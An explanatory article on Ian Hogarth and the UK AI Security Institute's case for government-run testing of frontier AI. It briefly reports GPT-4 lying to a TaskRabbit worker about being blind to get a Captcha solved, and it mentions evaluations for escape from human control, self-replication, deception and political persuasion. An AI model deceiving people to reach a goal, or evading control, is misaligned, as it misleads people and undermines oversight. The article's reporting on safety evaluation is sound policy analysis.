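# Ian Hogarth's argument that governments must build their own technical AI expertise

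## Who is Ian Hogarth, and how did he come to advise the British government on AI?

Ian Hogarth is a British technology entrepreneur and investor. In June 2023 he became the first chair of the UK government's AI safety body, now called the AI Security Institute. In AI policy he is known mainly for arguing that a state cannot govern the most advanced AI if it relies on AI companies to tell it what their systems can do, so it has to employ its own researchers to test those systems.

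### Frontier AI and evaluations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A chess program only plays chess, but a general-purpose model is a single large model, trained on an enormous body of data, that people can use to write, code, translate or plan. The frontier moves quickly, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was there when Hogarth took his post, would look weak beside the models of late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (a laboratory that began in London and that Google bought in 2014) led the field in 2023 and still do.

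The group is small because of the cost of training a frontier model, which takes a vast amount of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and test AI. In *Ian Hogarth*, a TIME profile from September 2023, Hogarth put the price of a single training run at $100 million.

Developers train an AI model rather than writing its abilities into it line by line, as they would with ordinary software, so they have to find out afterwards what it can do. A larger model may turn out to have skills that its predecessor lacked. Developers discover these through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. If officials want to know whether a new model would help a criminal break into a company, for example, testers can set up a simulated corporate network, tell the model to attack it, and see how far it gets. The AI Security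 Institute has a 32-step test like this, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster than that. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment testing.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the first ministry to house Hogarth's team. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT set out four early priorities for evaluations: abilities that would help malicious people do harm, damage to society such as manipulation and bias, weak safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. It also conceded that a test may fail to find the limits of what a model can do. The Institute would not certify any system as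 safe and would have no say over whether a company released one.

### From robots to start-ups

Hogarth described his background in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay the Financial Times published in April 2023. He built his first robot in 2002 as an engineering student at Cambridge, specialised in computer vision (programs that analyse images), and by 2005 had made a system that could learn to label breast-cancer biopsy images. In 2007 he co-founded Songkick, a live-music start-up that was sold ten years later.

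Hogarth returned to AI as an investor. From 2014 he backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, including Anthropic and the European defence company Helsing. In 2021 he set up a venture capital fund, Plural, with Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the payments company Wise. Plural has since moved its headquarters from London to Estonia, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. Since 2018 Hogarth has also written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of progress in the field, with another investor, Nathan Benaich. The report gave Hogarth a reputation for following the research as well as the deals.

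Investing also brought Hogarth into contact with the founders of AI companies. He told TIME that being around them taught him things about where the world was heading that "just weren't really visible in any public setting", and that this made him uncomfortable. He did not list those things for the magazine, and came closest to doing so in the essay.

### The Financial Times essay

The essay opens at a dinner at an AI researcher's London home in February 2023. Hogarth asked a guest how far away "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was. AGI usually refers to a computer system that can do any task a human can and generate new scientific knowledge. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest replied. Hogarth asked whether the guest should be warning people, and got no clear answer. He went home and thought about his four-year-old, and his shock turned to anger that a few private companies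 could make such important decisions without democratic oversight.

Hogarth acknowledged that one guest's opinion over dinner is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and noted that other experts' estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. The dinner is better evidence that people close to the work were privately saying alarming things that they were slow to say in public.

Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He was clear that nobody had built one, but he worried about how fast the attempt was moving. According to the essay, the compute used for the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold between 2012 and 2022, from about 10^16 operations to about 10^24. Investment in companies pursuing AGI had risen from $23 million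 in 2012, all of it to DeepMind, to $20 billion across at least eight organisations in 2023.

Work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values, had not kept up. Research for the 2021 *State of AI* report had found fewer than 100 people doing it across the main laboratories. DeepMind had 2 per cent of its staff on alignment, OpenAI about 7 per cent and Anthropic 42 per cent. Hogarth, who owned shares in Anthropic, still thought it was in the same race as the others.

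To show why this mattered, he described a test from before OpenAI released GPT-4. Testers prompted the model to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

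Hogarth's one direct claim about what governments knew was that only private companies had access to base models, "without any oversight from governments or academics". A base model is the unconstrained version of a model, before its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. The public uses only the trained version. Hogarth also believed that many people at the companies would welcome government intervention, because they had found no way to slow down on their own.

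On what governments should do, he had several proposals, some much bolder than others:

- Hold hearings and question the heads of AI companies under oath. Officials should ask when the companies expected to build God-like AI, demand a complete record of the security problems they had found in testing, and ask for evidence that they understood their own systems. Independent experts should be there to cross-examine them.
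- Regulate access to the most advanced hardware. Hogarth thought the chance to do so would last through 2023, while the laboratories waited for the chips they needed for their next models.
- Treat the pursuit of God-like AI like research that makes viruses more dangerous, under the strictest controls, and treat narrower AI products more like new drugs.
- Turn the leading companies into a body like Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", all work on God-like AI would happen inside one highly secure facility, the law would forbid it everywhere else, and nothing could go on sale until its makers had proved it safe.

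Only the hearings in Hogarth's essay bear on expertise, and they are a way to get knowledge from the companies. Officials would ask the questions, and outside specialists would judge the answers. The essay did not propose that a government hire researchers and test the models itself. By September 2023, three months into the job, Hogarth was talking to TIME about a government doing both.

Many people in the field rejected the essay's premise, and Hogarth reported some of their objections. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, regarded talk of existentially dangerous AI as hype that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, mocked people with Hogarth's concerns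 as "doomers". Hogarth answered that present and future harms overlap and that the industry had enough money to address both. He thought much of the disagreement was about how soon AGI would arrive and whether it would be God-like or only as clever as a person.

That disagreement matters more for some of his proposals than for others. The Island makes sense only if God-like AI is a real possibility, while asking a company what its tests have found is reasonable on almost any view of the future, including Gebru's.

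### The appointment

On 18 June 2023, two months after the essay, the government announced that Hogarth would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, in a press release titled *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model trained on massive data sets.) The government had committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce in April. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street that year, and later told The New York Times that the pace of progress was "surprising even to them".

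Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State at DSIT. He took no pay and agreed to give up his holdings in companies that build foundation models, including Anthropic. The government said it chose him for his commercial experience and his connections across the AI sector. The Taskforce's immediate job was to do safety research before the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was to host that November, but ministers also wanted it to help the country profit from the technology.

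The post was much narrower than what the essay had proposed. It came with money and access to the Prime Minister, but the announcement gave Hogarth no power to restrict chips, halt a training run or put anyone under oath. The companies' promise to give the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models was voluntary. Hogarth's priorities also shifted. He told TIME that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as AI coding tools that could help with cyberattacks and AI that could make dangerous pathogens easier to design. He believed that no state had invested more than the £100 million in AI safety, though by his own estimate the sum would barely have paid for one training run.

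### One body, four names

The organisation Hogarth chaired has changed its name three times.

| From | Name |
|---|---|
| June 2023 (Hogarth's appointment) | Foundation Model Taskforce |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute |

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, turning a temporary taskforce into a permanent research organisation. DSIT stressed that the institute was not a regulator.

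A Labour government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State at DSIT, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to his letter to the chair of a Commons select committee. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on": chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. "Always" is a stretch, because the evaluation priorities DSIT published in 2023 included both biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

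In July 2026 the government merged DSIT, the Institute's ministry, into a new business department, as ITPro reported in *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. The Institute now falls within the Cabinet Office duties of the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Those duties also cover an "AI Taskforce", which is separate from the one Hogarth started with.

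### Is Hogarth still the chair?

Hogarth probably served until December 2025, although the official record is patchy. Some websites wrongly say he left in February 2025. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, the official register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists three consecutive terms, the first from June 2023 to December 2024, a short second one to 9 February 2025, and a third from 10 February to 9 December 2025. The websites may have mistaken the end of the second term for his departure. DSIT recorded his reappointment in an update note to the register on 24 February.

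Sources conflict on whether Hogarth remained chair of the AI Security Institute after December 2025. On 18 December a minister, Ian Murray (2025), listed his chairmanship among appointments "that have now ended" in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to a parliamentary question. (The same answer gives the time commitment for his third term as ten days a year.) But in May 2026 The New York Times, which had interviewed Hogarth, described him as the current chair. The institute's website also listed him as chair in June 2026, on a page that named the correct interim director for that date, which suggests the page was up to date. Most likely, ministers renewed the appointment or let him carry on after Murray's answer.

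UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, became the Institute's director in August 2026. In September the government made Jade Leung, until then the Institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) does not name the chair. Neither announcement reports that Hogarth has left, but the last firm evidence that he is chair dates from June.

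## Why did Hogarth say governments cannot rely on AI companies to judge their own systems?

Hogarth argued that governments needed their own testers because the people who understood frontier AI had left public institutions for private companies, leaving those companies as the only judges of their own products. He made this argument most fully on 12 September 2023, eleven weeks into the job, to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was opening an inquiry into large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Two of the three other witnesses at the session disagreed with parts of his argument.

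### The comparison with IVF

Hogarth's main example came from another witness, Jean Innes, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. She reminded the committee that the first successful IVF came in 1978 and that Parliament passed a law on it in 1990. The country had time to think in between, helped by a report from an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, but Innes said of AI that "we do not have 12 years."

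Innes had used IVF to make a point about time. Hogarth used the same example to make a point about people, saying in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that Britain had coped with IVF because "there was fundamental public sector capacity around that technology". He said universities had a great deal of expertise that the country could draw on to decide where to set limits. He told the peers that AI lacked this state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do a job itself, and that building it was the Taskforce's core objective.

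In AI, Hogarth said, brilliant academics such as Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had moved into the private sector, where they used start-ups to gather the compute and data for ever larger systems. Earlier in the session he had cited "The Bitter Lesson", a post by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that using more computation is all that matters in the long run. If Sutton is right, ambitious researchers will tend to go wherever there is the most compute, which by 2023 was outside universities.

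Innes agreed that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories, and said from experience inside a government department that people who understood it were hard to find there. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, disagreed, and said Hogarth's talk of a lack of expertise in government made him "a little annoyed". Lawrence had been working with government for seven years, and he said people were overlooking, among other things, the Turing Institute and two publicly funded research hubs, at £30 million each.

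Hogarth's contrast with IVF is accurate for testing unreleased models, but it was too pessimistic about British expertise in general. Lawrence was right that ministers had AI experts to call on. Those experts could advise a minister on how language models work, but finding out what an unreleased model can do takes access to the model, compute and staff with the time to run the tests.

### Marking their own homework

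Hogarth gave the committee two examples of companies assessing their own systems. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document that summarised its safety tests and explained why it thought the model was fit for public release. DeepMind did something similar for AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, examining whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

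He praised both efforts as "earnest" and accused neither company of hiding anything, but he objected to companies "marking their own homework". Each company ran the tests, decided what counted as a pass, and stood to gain from the release. He thought this could not continue with a technology this powerful.

Put this way, the argument holds even if every AI company is honest. Its weakness is that neither example shows a company's self-assessment going wrong, and Hogarth did not tell the peers of any danger that a company had missed and an outsider would have caught. In 2023 he based his case on the companies' incentives and on how much was at stake.

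Hogarth had made the same point five days before the hearing, in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), where he wrote that evaluations had to come from "a neutral third party". The argument also requires that this third party can do more than read what the company sends. Hogarth's example was cybersecurity. He told the committee that finding out how much a model could help a hacker requires people who know how to fine-tune it (train it further on narrower material) and who understand how far that can extend its abilities. A model that does badly when a tester types in a question may do much better after fine-tuning, and testers can't learn this from a system card.

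Hogarth also thought the companies lacked knowledge that only the state had. They had been trying to work out the national security implications of their software by themselves, while the British experts who had spent their careers on cyber and biological attacks worked elsewhere. Testing a model for biological risk takes both kinds of expert, since someone has to get the best answers out of the model and someone has to recognise which would help an attacker.

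The Taskforce's advisory board was his first attempt to bring them together. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sat on it with Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. Hogarth believed the four had never shared a board before.

Some people in the industry doubted that a government could do any of this. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said of AI in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted the remark in the progress report and replied that it "cannot be true if society is to successfully navigate" the pace of AI.

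That reply is logically weak, because needing experts does not mean you have them. By Hogarth's own account, his department employed just one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, so Schmidt's remark was nearly accurate as a description of its staff. Hogarth's real answer was that governments could hire experts. He quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the public sector had a "lack of will", and replied that the Taskforce had plenty of will. He also had a practical reason to think the state could catch up, since safety research, he told TIME, was "much less capital-intensive" than training frontier models.

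At the hearing, Lawrence said that Schmidt's solution was to back the large technology companies, and that leaving them in control would be "autocracy by the back door". Lawrence therefore shared Hogarth's worry about who would end up in charge, despite disliking his account of what government lacked.

### Where were the ethicists?

Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked the toughest questions and used Hogarth's IVF comparison to challenge him. She pointed out that Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, and that Hogarth's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Several of the peers had just spent six months on online safety, which is largely about protecting vulnerable people in everyday life. Harding thought he was building a "single-discipline" team and could not see how AI researchers alone would design good guardrails.

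With the November summit seven weeks away, Hogarth asked for patience and said that the security risks were urgent. He said they also affected everyday life, as when the WannaCry cyberattack disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and did £90 million of damage. One board member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, came from outside AI and security. She was a family doctor who could represent surgeries where patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Hogarth called the rest "a sequencing challenge". The Taskforce would put national security first while starting to build capacity in other areas. He added that start-ups had taught him to focus, because "If you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing."

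That is a reasonable answer about timing for a small new team with a deadline, but it does not really address Harding's point about who decides what to look for. Choosing which harms to test first is partly a judgement about what matters, and a cybersecurity specialist has no special authority on that. Hogarth could have given a better reply. The progress report had just announced that the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how to govern new technology, would join the Taskforce on secondment to develop "social evaluations".

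Later research supported part of what Harding said. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe for people and society in real-world conditions. It recommended that governments combine them with codes of practice, incident reporting and monitoring after release. Hogarth had already moved towards a similar view. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), he wrote that many risks would come from how people deployed a model, and that it was also necessary to ask whether society was resilient. The AI Security Institute was about to launch a programme on societal resilience.

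### The complaint about open models

Ben Brooks spoke for Stability AI, a British company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its models are open, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Brooks welcomed the Taskforce and Hogarth's appointment, but thought the government was too taken with frontier models from "two, three or maybe four companies" around San Francisco. He argued that most organisations would do better with small models that they could inspect and run themselves. He said France had put €40 million into open-source development in the short time since the Taskforce was set up, alongside €500 million for grass-roots work on language models.

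He also described how quickly open models spread. Within days of Meta releasing Llama 2, Stability AI had its own fine-tuned version. For a while that version was the best open language model in the world, and people downloaded it about 300,000 times in a month.

Open models partly ease the problem Hogarth described, because anyone can download and test them without asking the developer's permission or taking its word for what they do. But they also make it harder to judge the risks, since thousands of people may modify a model and a test of the original reveals little about the modified versions. Hogarth told the committee that GPT-3 had been the only model of its size when OpenAI trained it, and that by 2023 there were probably more than a hundred.

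Hogarth did not answer the charge of neglect directly. He came closest later, when a peer asked where the balance of power would lie between big companies and open-source AI, and he criticised both. He said that with closed models such as GPT-4, nobody outside the company knew what data had gone into training, the richest developers tended to get richer, and a government might have to feed sensitive data into a foreign company's system. But he said open release was often a business strategy too. It was irreversible, it could speed up a race already moving faster than safety work, and criminals had adapted open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. He compared it to research on making viruses more dangerous, which nobody does in the open.

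Brooks said he agreed with a lot of that. He expected that developers of the largest models would one day have to put them through a robust evaluation for dangerous abilities before release, and that government would play an important part. He and Hogarth disagreed much more about where public money should go than about whether anyone should check the most powerful models.

### From alarm to "optimism and empiricism"

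Hogarth's tone changed a good deal after his Financial Times essay. According to TIME's profile of him, the essay warned that the race to God-like AI could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Five months later, he did not mention extinction when he spoke to the Lords. He mentioned superintelligent AI once, as what investors were paying for, and focused on the dangers of cyberattacks and biological attacks.

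By May 2024 he sounded more like a minister, and what he wrote was very different from the essay's "Island" proposal. The last part of the fourth progress report, which he titled "Optimism and empiricism", began with AI's economic promise, including an industry worth more than £3.7 billion a year to Britain. It also warned that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation".

It is hard to know how far Hogarth had changed his mind, because he was writing as the chair of a government body and presented these points as the principles of the government's strategy. He still argued for expertise, and described the Institute's core work as building the capacity to measure risks so that policymakers were informed. He expected this to matter more as companies built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions, and thought "technical experts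 in the heart of government" could be especially valuable in that area. In the essay he had considered the danger already great enough to justify strict controls, but now he put measuring the risks first.

When the Institute changed its name in February 2025, Hogarth said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." This was an exaggeration, like Kyle's "always". Fortune (2025) pointed out that the Institute had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI used by transport and emergency services.

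Security came first, as Hogarth had told Harding it would. He had also told her that work on other areas would continue in parallel, and some of it did. According to The New York Times, the Institute published a study in 2025 showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

Hogarth's comments in that newspaper's May 2026 article were brief and mild. He said he believed in "getting the technology right" and that "the government has a role to play". Rishi Sunak repeated the line about companies marking their own homework, adding that marking it "is the job of democratic institutions". Over three years Hogarth had come to emphasize different dangers and had stopped talking about drastic controls, but he still believed that the state needs its own people to test these systems.

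### Do the testers have to work for the state?

The homework argument shows that someone other than the developer should test a model, but not that the tester has to be a civil servant. The Taskforce's own list of partners is good evidence that they need not be. ARC Evals, a non-profit later renamed METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Taskforce also planned to work with the research organisations RAND and Redwood Research, and with Trail of Bits, a commercial cybersecurity firm. Brooks gave the Lords another example, a public event in Las Vegas where researchers had sent hundreds of thousands of messages to AI models to try to make them misbehave.

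Hogarth tended to conflate two reasons for having government testers. One is that whoever tests a model should have no stake in the result. The other is that a government needs people on its own staff who understand AI systems.

Independence is the weaker reason for using state employees. A developer that picks its own auditor does create a conflict of interest, as LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues. But the paper's remedy is compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money behind their judgement of the risk and would not require government testers.

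Governments also have interests of their own, and a government that wants an AI company's help with growth has a reason not to embarrass it. No AI company pays the salaries of the Institute's researchers, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes them as working "away from the conflicts of interest they’d face in the industry". But the press release that announced the Institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic. Under it, the government would explore using the company's Claude models in public services and hoped for economic growth in return. In his speech that day, Kyle said the Institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the deal affected any test.

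People also move between government and AI companies. A recent example is Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, who moved to Anthropic. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) complained that British start-ups would now face the country's "best-connected AI lobbyist". Clifford was an adviser and not a tester, so his move does not discredit any of the Institute's results, but it does show that a public role does not guarantee distance from the industry.

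In-house knowledge is a much better reason. A non-profit can give a minister an excellent report, but someone in government has to be able to judge whether the tests were any good, what they left out and what to ask the company next. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the Institute's mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding" of how safe frontier systems are. Many governments still lack this. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, one respondent blamed policymakers' "dependence on industry voices" and their lack of any independent capacity for evaluation. That is only one person's comment, but it is almost exactly Hogarth's complaint.

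State employees can also work with secret information. A test of whether an AI system would help someone make a biological weapon is better if its designers know what the intelligence agencies know about real attackers, and few non-profits could get that information. An analysis by CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes the strength of the Institute's partnership with the American government to Britain's membership of Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network of five English-speaking countries.

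A government does not have to run every test itself. According to the same CEPA analysis, different risks call for different specialists, such as METR for self-replication and Apollo Research, a London start-up, for deceptive behaviour. A government could buy in much of its testing and keep a smaller expert team to commission and judge the work, which is close to how the Taskforce started out.

That would not fix the shortage of people that Hogarth described to the Lords. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification should become its own profession, like financial auditing, but acknowledges that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies that build the models. Non-profits, auditors and governments all have to recruit from those companies.

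## How did he try to build an expert team inside government?

Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". In practice that meant a small team that hired quickly, a chair from outside the civil service, a senior official to run it day to day, and the Prime Minister's backing.

Ministers modelled Hogarth's team on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Like Hogarth, its chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who took no pay and reported to the prime minister. But her team chose and bought products that drug companies were already developing, so most of its work ended once the vaccines arrived. Hogarth had to build expertise that the state lacked, and keep the people who had it for as long as companies went on releasing new models.

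The senior official was Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office in Downing Street until Rishi Sunak released him. Before that, he had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. Ilott's knowledge of how to get things done in Whitehall complemented Hogarth's knowledge of the researchers and companies. Hogarth told the Lords that he was doing the government job on top of a full-time one elsewhere.

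### The rules that still applied

According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, this start-up played "by the same rules as the rest of government". It was part of DSIT, and the department's top official, the Permanent Secretary, answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's spending as its Accounting Officer. The Treasury's normal spending controls applied, as did the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the government's rules on which jobs people may take after they leave.

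The Taskforce could therefore move faster than other teams only where the rules left room for it or someone agreed to an exception. In May 2024 Hogarth invited readers of his fourth progress report to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay about his two years as one of the Institute's most senior scientists, Geoffrey Irving (2026) wrote that friction with government had fallen in many ways. He found that officials tend to give a team more freedom when it gets results by doing things differently.

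### Hogarth's own investments

A chair recruited from the industry was likely to have a financial stake in it. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, told Hogarth in September 2023 that such an appointment inevitably involved some conflict of interest, which had to be managed. She asked how he was managing his, given that his fund was still investing in new technology.

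Hogarth said this had been his biggest worry about taking the job. He and Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, reviewed all his investments, identified those within the Taskforce's remit and agreed what to do about each, including selling some. He called it "reasonably expensive", and saw "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job. According to TIME, he sold stakes in companies building foundation models and in companies building safety tools for them. The safety companies mattered because the Taskforce could have become their customer, or made their products more valuable by recommending a particular kind of test.

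Stowell wanted the details made public, for Hogarth's protection as much as anyone's. Hogarth agreed, but said the sales were commercially sensitive and publication should wait until they were complete. DSIT later published the register of his outside interests.

Selling the shares dealt with the most obvious problem, that Hogarth might profit when a company he was testing did well. He was still a working venture capitalist with a general interest in how the government treated technology start-ups. Such an interest is hard to avoid in a chair who knows the industry.

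Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic raised the issue again in 2026. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he gave up the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, after an MP expressed concern about a conflict of interest.

### Equal equipment, unequal pay

Hogarth wanted to give government researchers "the same resources to work on AI Safety" that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. He meant compute and access to the companies' models, not equal pay.

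To get computing power, the Taskforce first worked with the data science team at 10 Downing Street, so that its researchers could start fine-tuning models and studying their inner workings. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised AI chips. Hogarth said this would narrow the "compute divide" between industry and everyone else. By 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. Its access to the companies' models still depended on their voluntary promise.

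Government researchers still lacked some of what a company's own staff had. Irving wrote that some safety research is easiest to do inside an AI company, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or full access to the internals of the most capable models. But he had come to think he used to overrate this research. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged at a company, a view he now called "a bad take".

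In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, in October 2023, Hogarth wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He had told the Lords a month earlier that the people he wanted were being offered ten times as much to stay in the private sector. The leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field.

He told TIME that summer that neither his budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier to hiring, because "a community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. By October he was calling recruitment the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. Both may have been true if the keenest people came first and he then had to persuade researchers who were happy where they were.

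*Research Engineer*, a June 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, lists five salary levels for the government role. The lowest runs from £65,000 to £75,000, the next three each start £20,000 higher than the one before, and the highest is a flat £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance", which at the top level is £70,395, nearly half the total. The Institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, but none of the allowance, into a pension. At the top level this adds about £21,600 a year.

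These salaries are good by public-sector standards but low for the best people in the industry. The Alan Turing Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026), an advert from the same month for a job in AI and cybersecurity, offered £45,505 to £51,465. TIME reported in 2023 that world-leading machine-learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year, and ten times the AI Security Institute's top salary would be £1.45 million. Both comparisons with industry are three years old and describe top researchers, so the gap is probably much smaller for an ordinary engineer, though someone like Irving could be giving up nine-tenths of what he might earn.

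### What £100 million could buy

Baroness Harding told Hogarth that AI researchers were expensive but £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them". He asked in reply how many the country should have. He told the peers that most of the spending so far had gone on bringing researchers into government.

The same money, $126 million by TIME's conversion, would barely have covered one frontier training run. When Stowell asked if Britain would ever have a "sovereign" language model, Hogarth wondered whether that was a good use of taxpayers' money when the country could adapt an older open model for much less. He expected companies to be using billion-dollar computing clusters within a year.

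Safety research was affordable because developers had already paid to train the models. A team can test a finished model without building its own. It needs staff, enough compute to run the model and perhaps fine-tune it, and the developer's permission if the model is unreleased. Hogarth's argument works well for evaluations, but less well for some of the other research he wanted, such as large-scale experiments on how models work internally. He gave those experiments as one reason for needing a supercomputer. Safety research looks cheap partly because the Taskforce's £100 million leaves out most of the cost of public supercomputers.

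The annual budget has also grown. Neil Lawrence told the Lords that the £100 million was spread over five years, which would be £20 million a year. The Institute now reports funding of £66 million a year.

### Counting the researchers

Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD two months earlier to advise the Secretary of State. Eleven weeks later there were ten researchers. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 23 researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year.

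Hogarth preferred to measure the team by its researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI, which he called its core performance indicator.

| Date | Researchers | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | 10 | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – |
| 2026 | over 100 technical staff | – |

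Counting years of experience has an advantage over counting people because a manager can't raise the total much by hiring a lot of beginners. It also shows that the team was becoming more senior. The ten researchers in September 2023 averaged about five years each. At that average, October's total of 150 years would have required 30 people, but the team had only 23 the following February, when they averaged more than seven years. So when Hogarth wrote in October that he had "tripled the capacity" of the team, part of the increase probably came from hiring more experienced people.

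Otherwise the measure is a poor guide to what a team can do. Fifty people with a year's experience each score the same as five people with ten years each. A biosecurity specialist and a cybersecurity specialist count equally, even if the team has plenty of one and none of the other. Hogarth gave no rule for counting people like Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who kept his university post while he was the Taskforce's research director. The total also rises as existing staff gain experience, by about five years every three months for a team of 20. And growth of 1,600 per cent in 11 weeks looks less remarkable given that it started from one person. Hogarth's next progress report, in May 2024, left the measure out and gave only the number of researchers.

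The headcounts are more useful, although "technical staff" in 2026 is probably a broader group than "technical researchers" in 2024. Even so, Hogarth said in September 2023 that he planned to make the team ten times bigger, and it did grow that much. The Institute as a whole is larger still. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes it as growing from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years.

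### Hiring around the normal process

The civil service normally has to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which is slow. The AI researchers the Institute wanted were used to applying for a job and starting it within a week. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the Institute asked for help in 2024, and that the two got round the problem by trying out what the commission calls "class approvals".

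Under a class approval, the commission agrees in advance to a type of job and a way of filling it, so the department does not have to seek approval for each hire. The Institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The commission started with a small number of posts, raised the limit as it gained confidence in the process, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. This may be the clearest example of Hogarth's start-up changing how the rest of government works.

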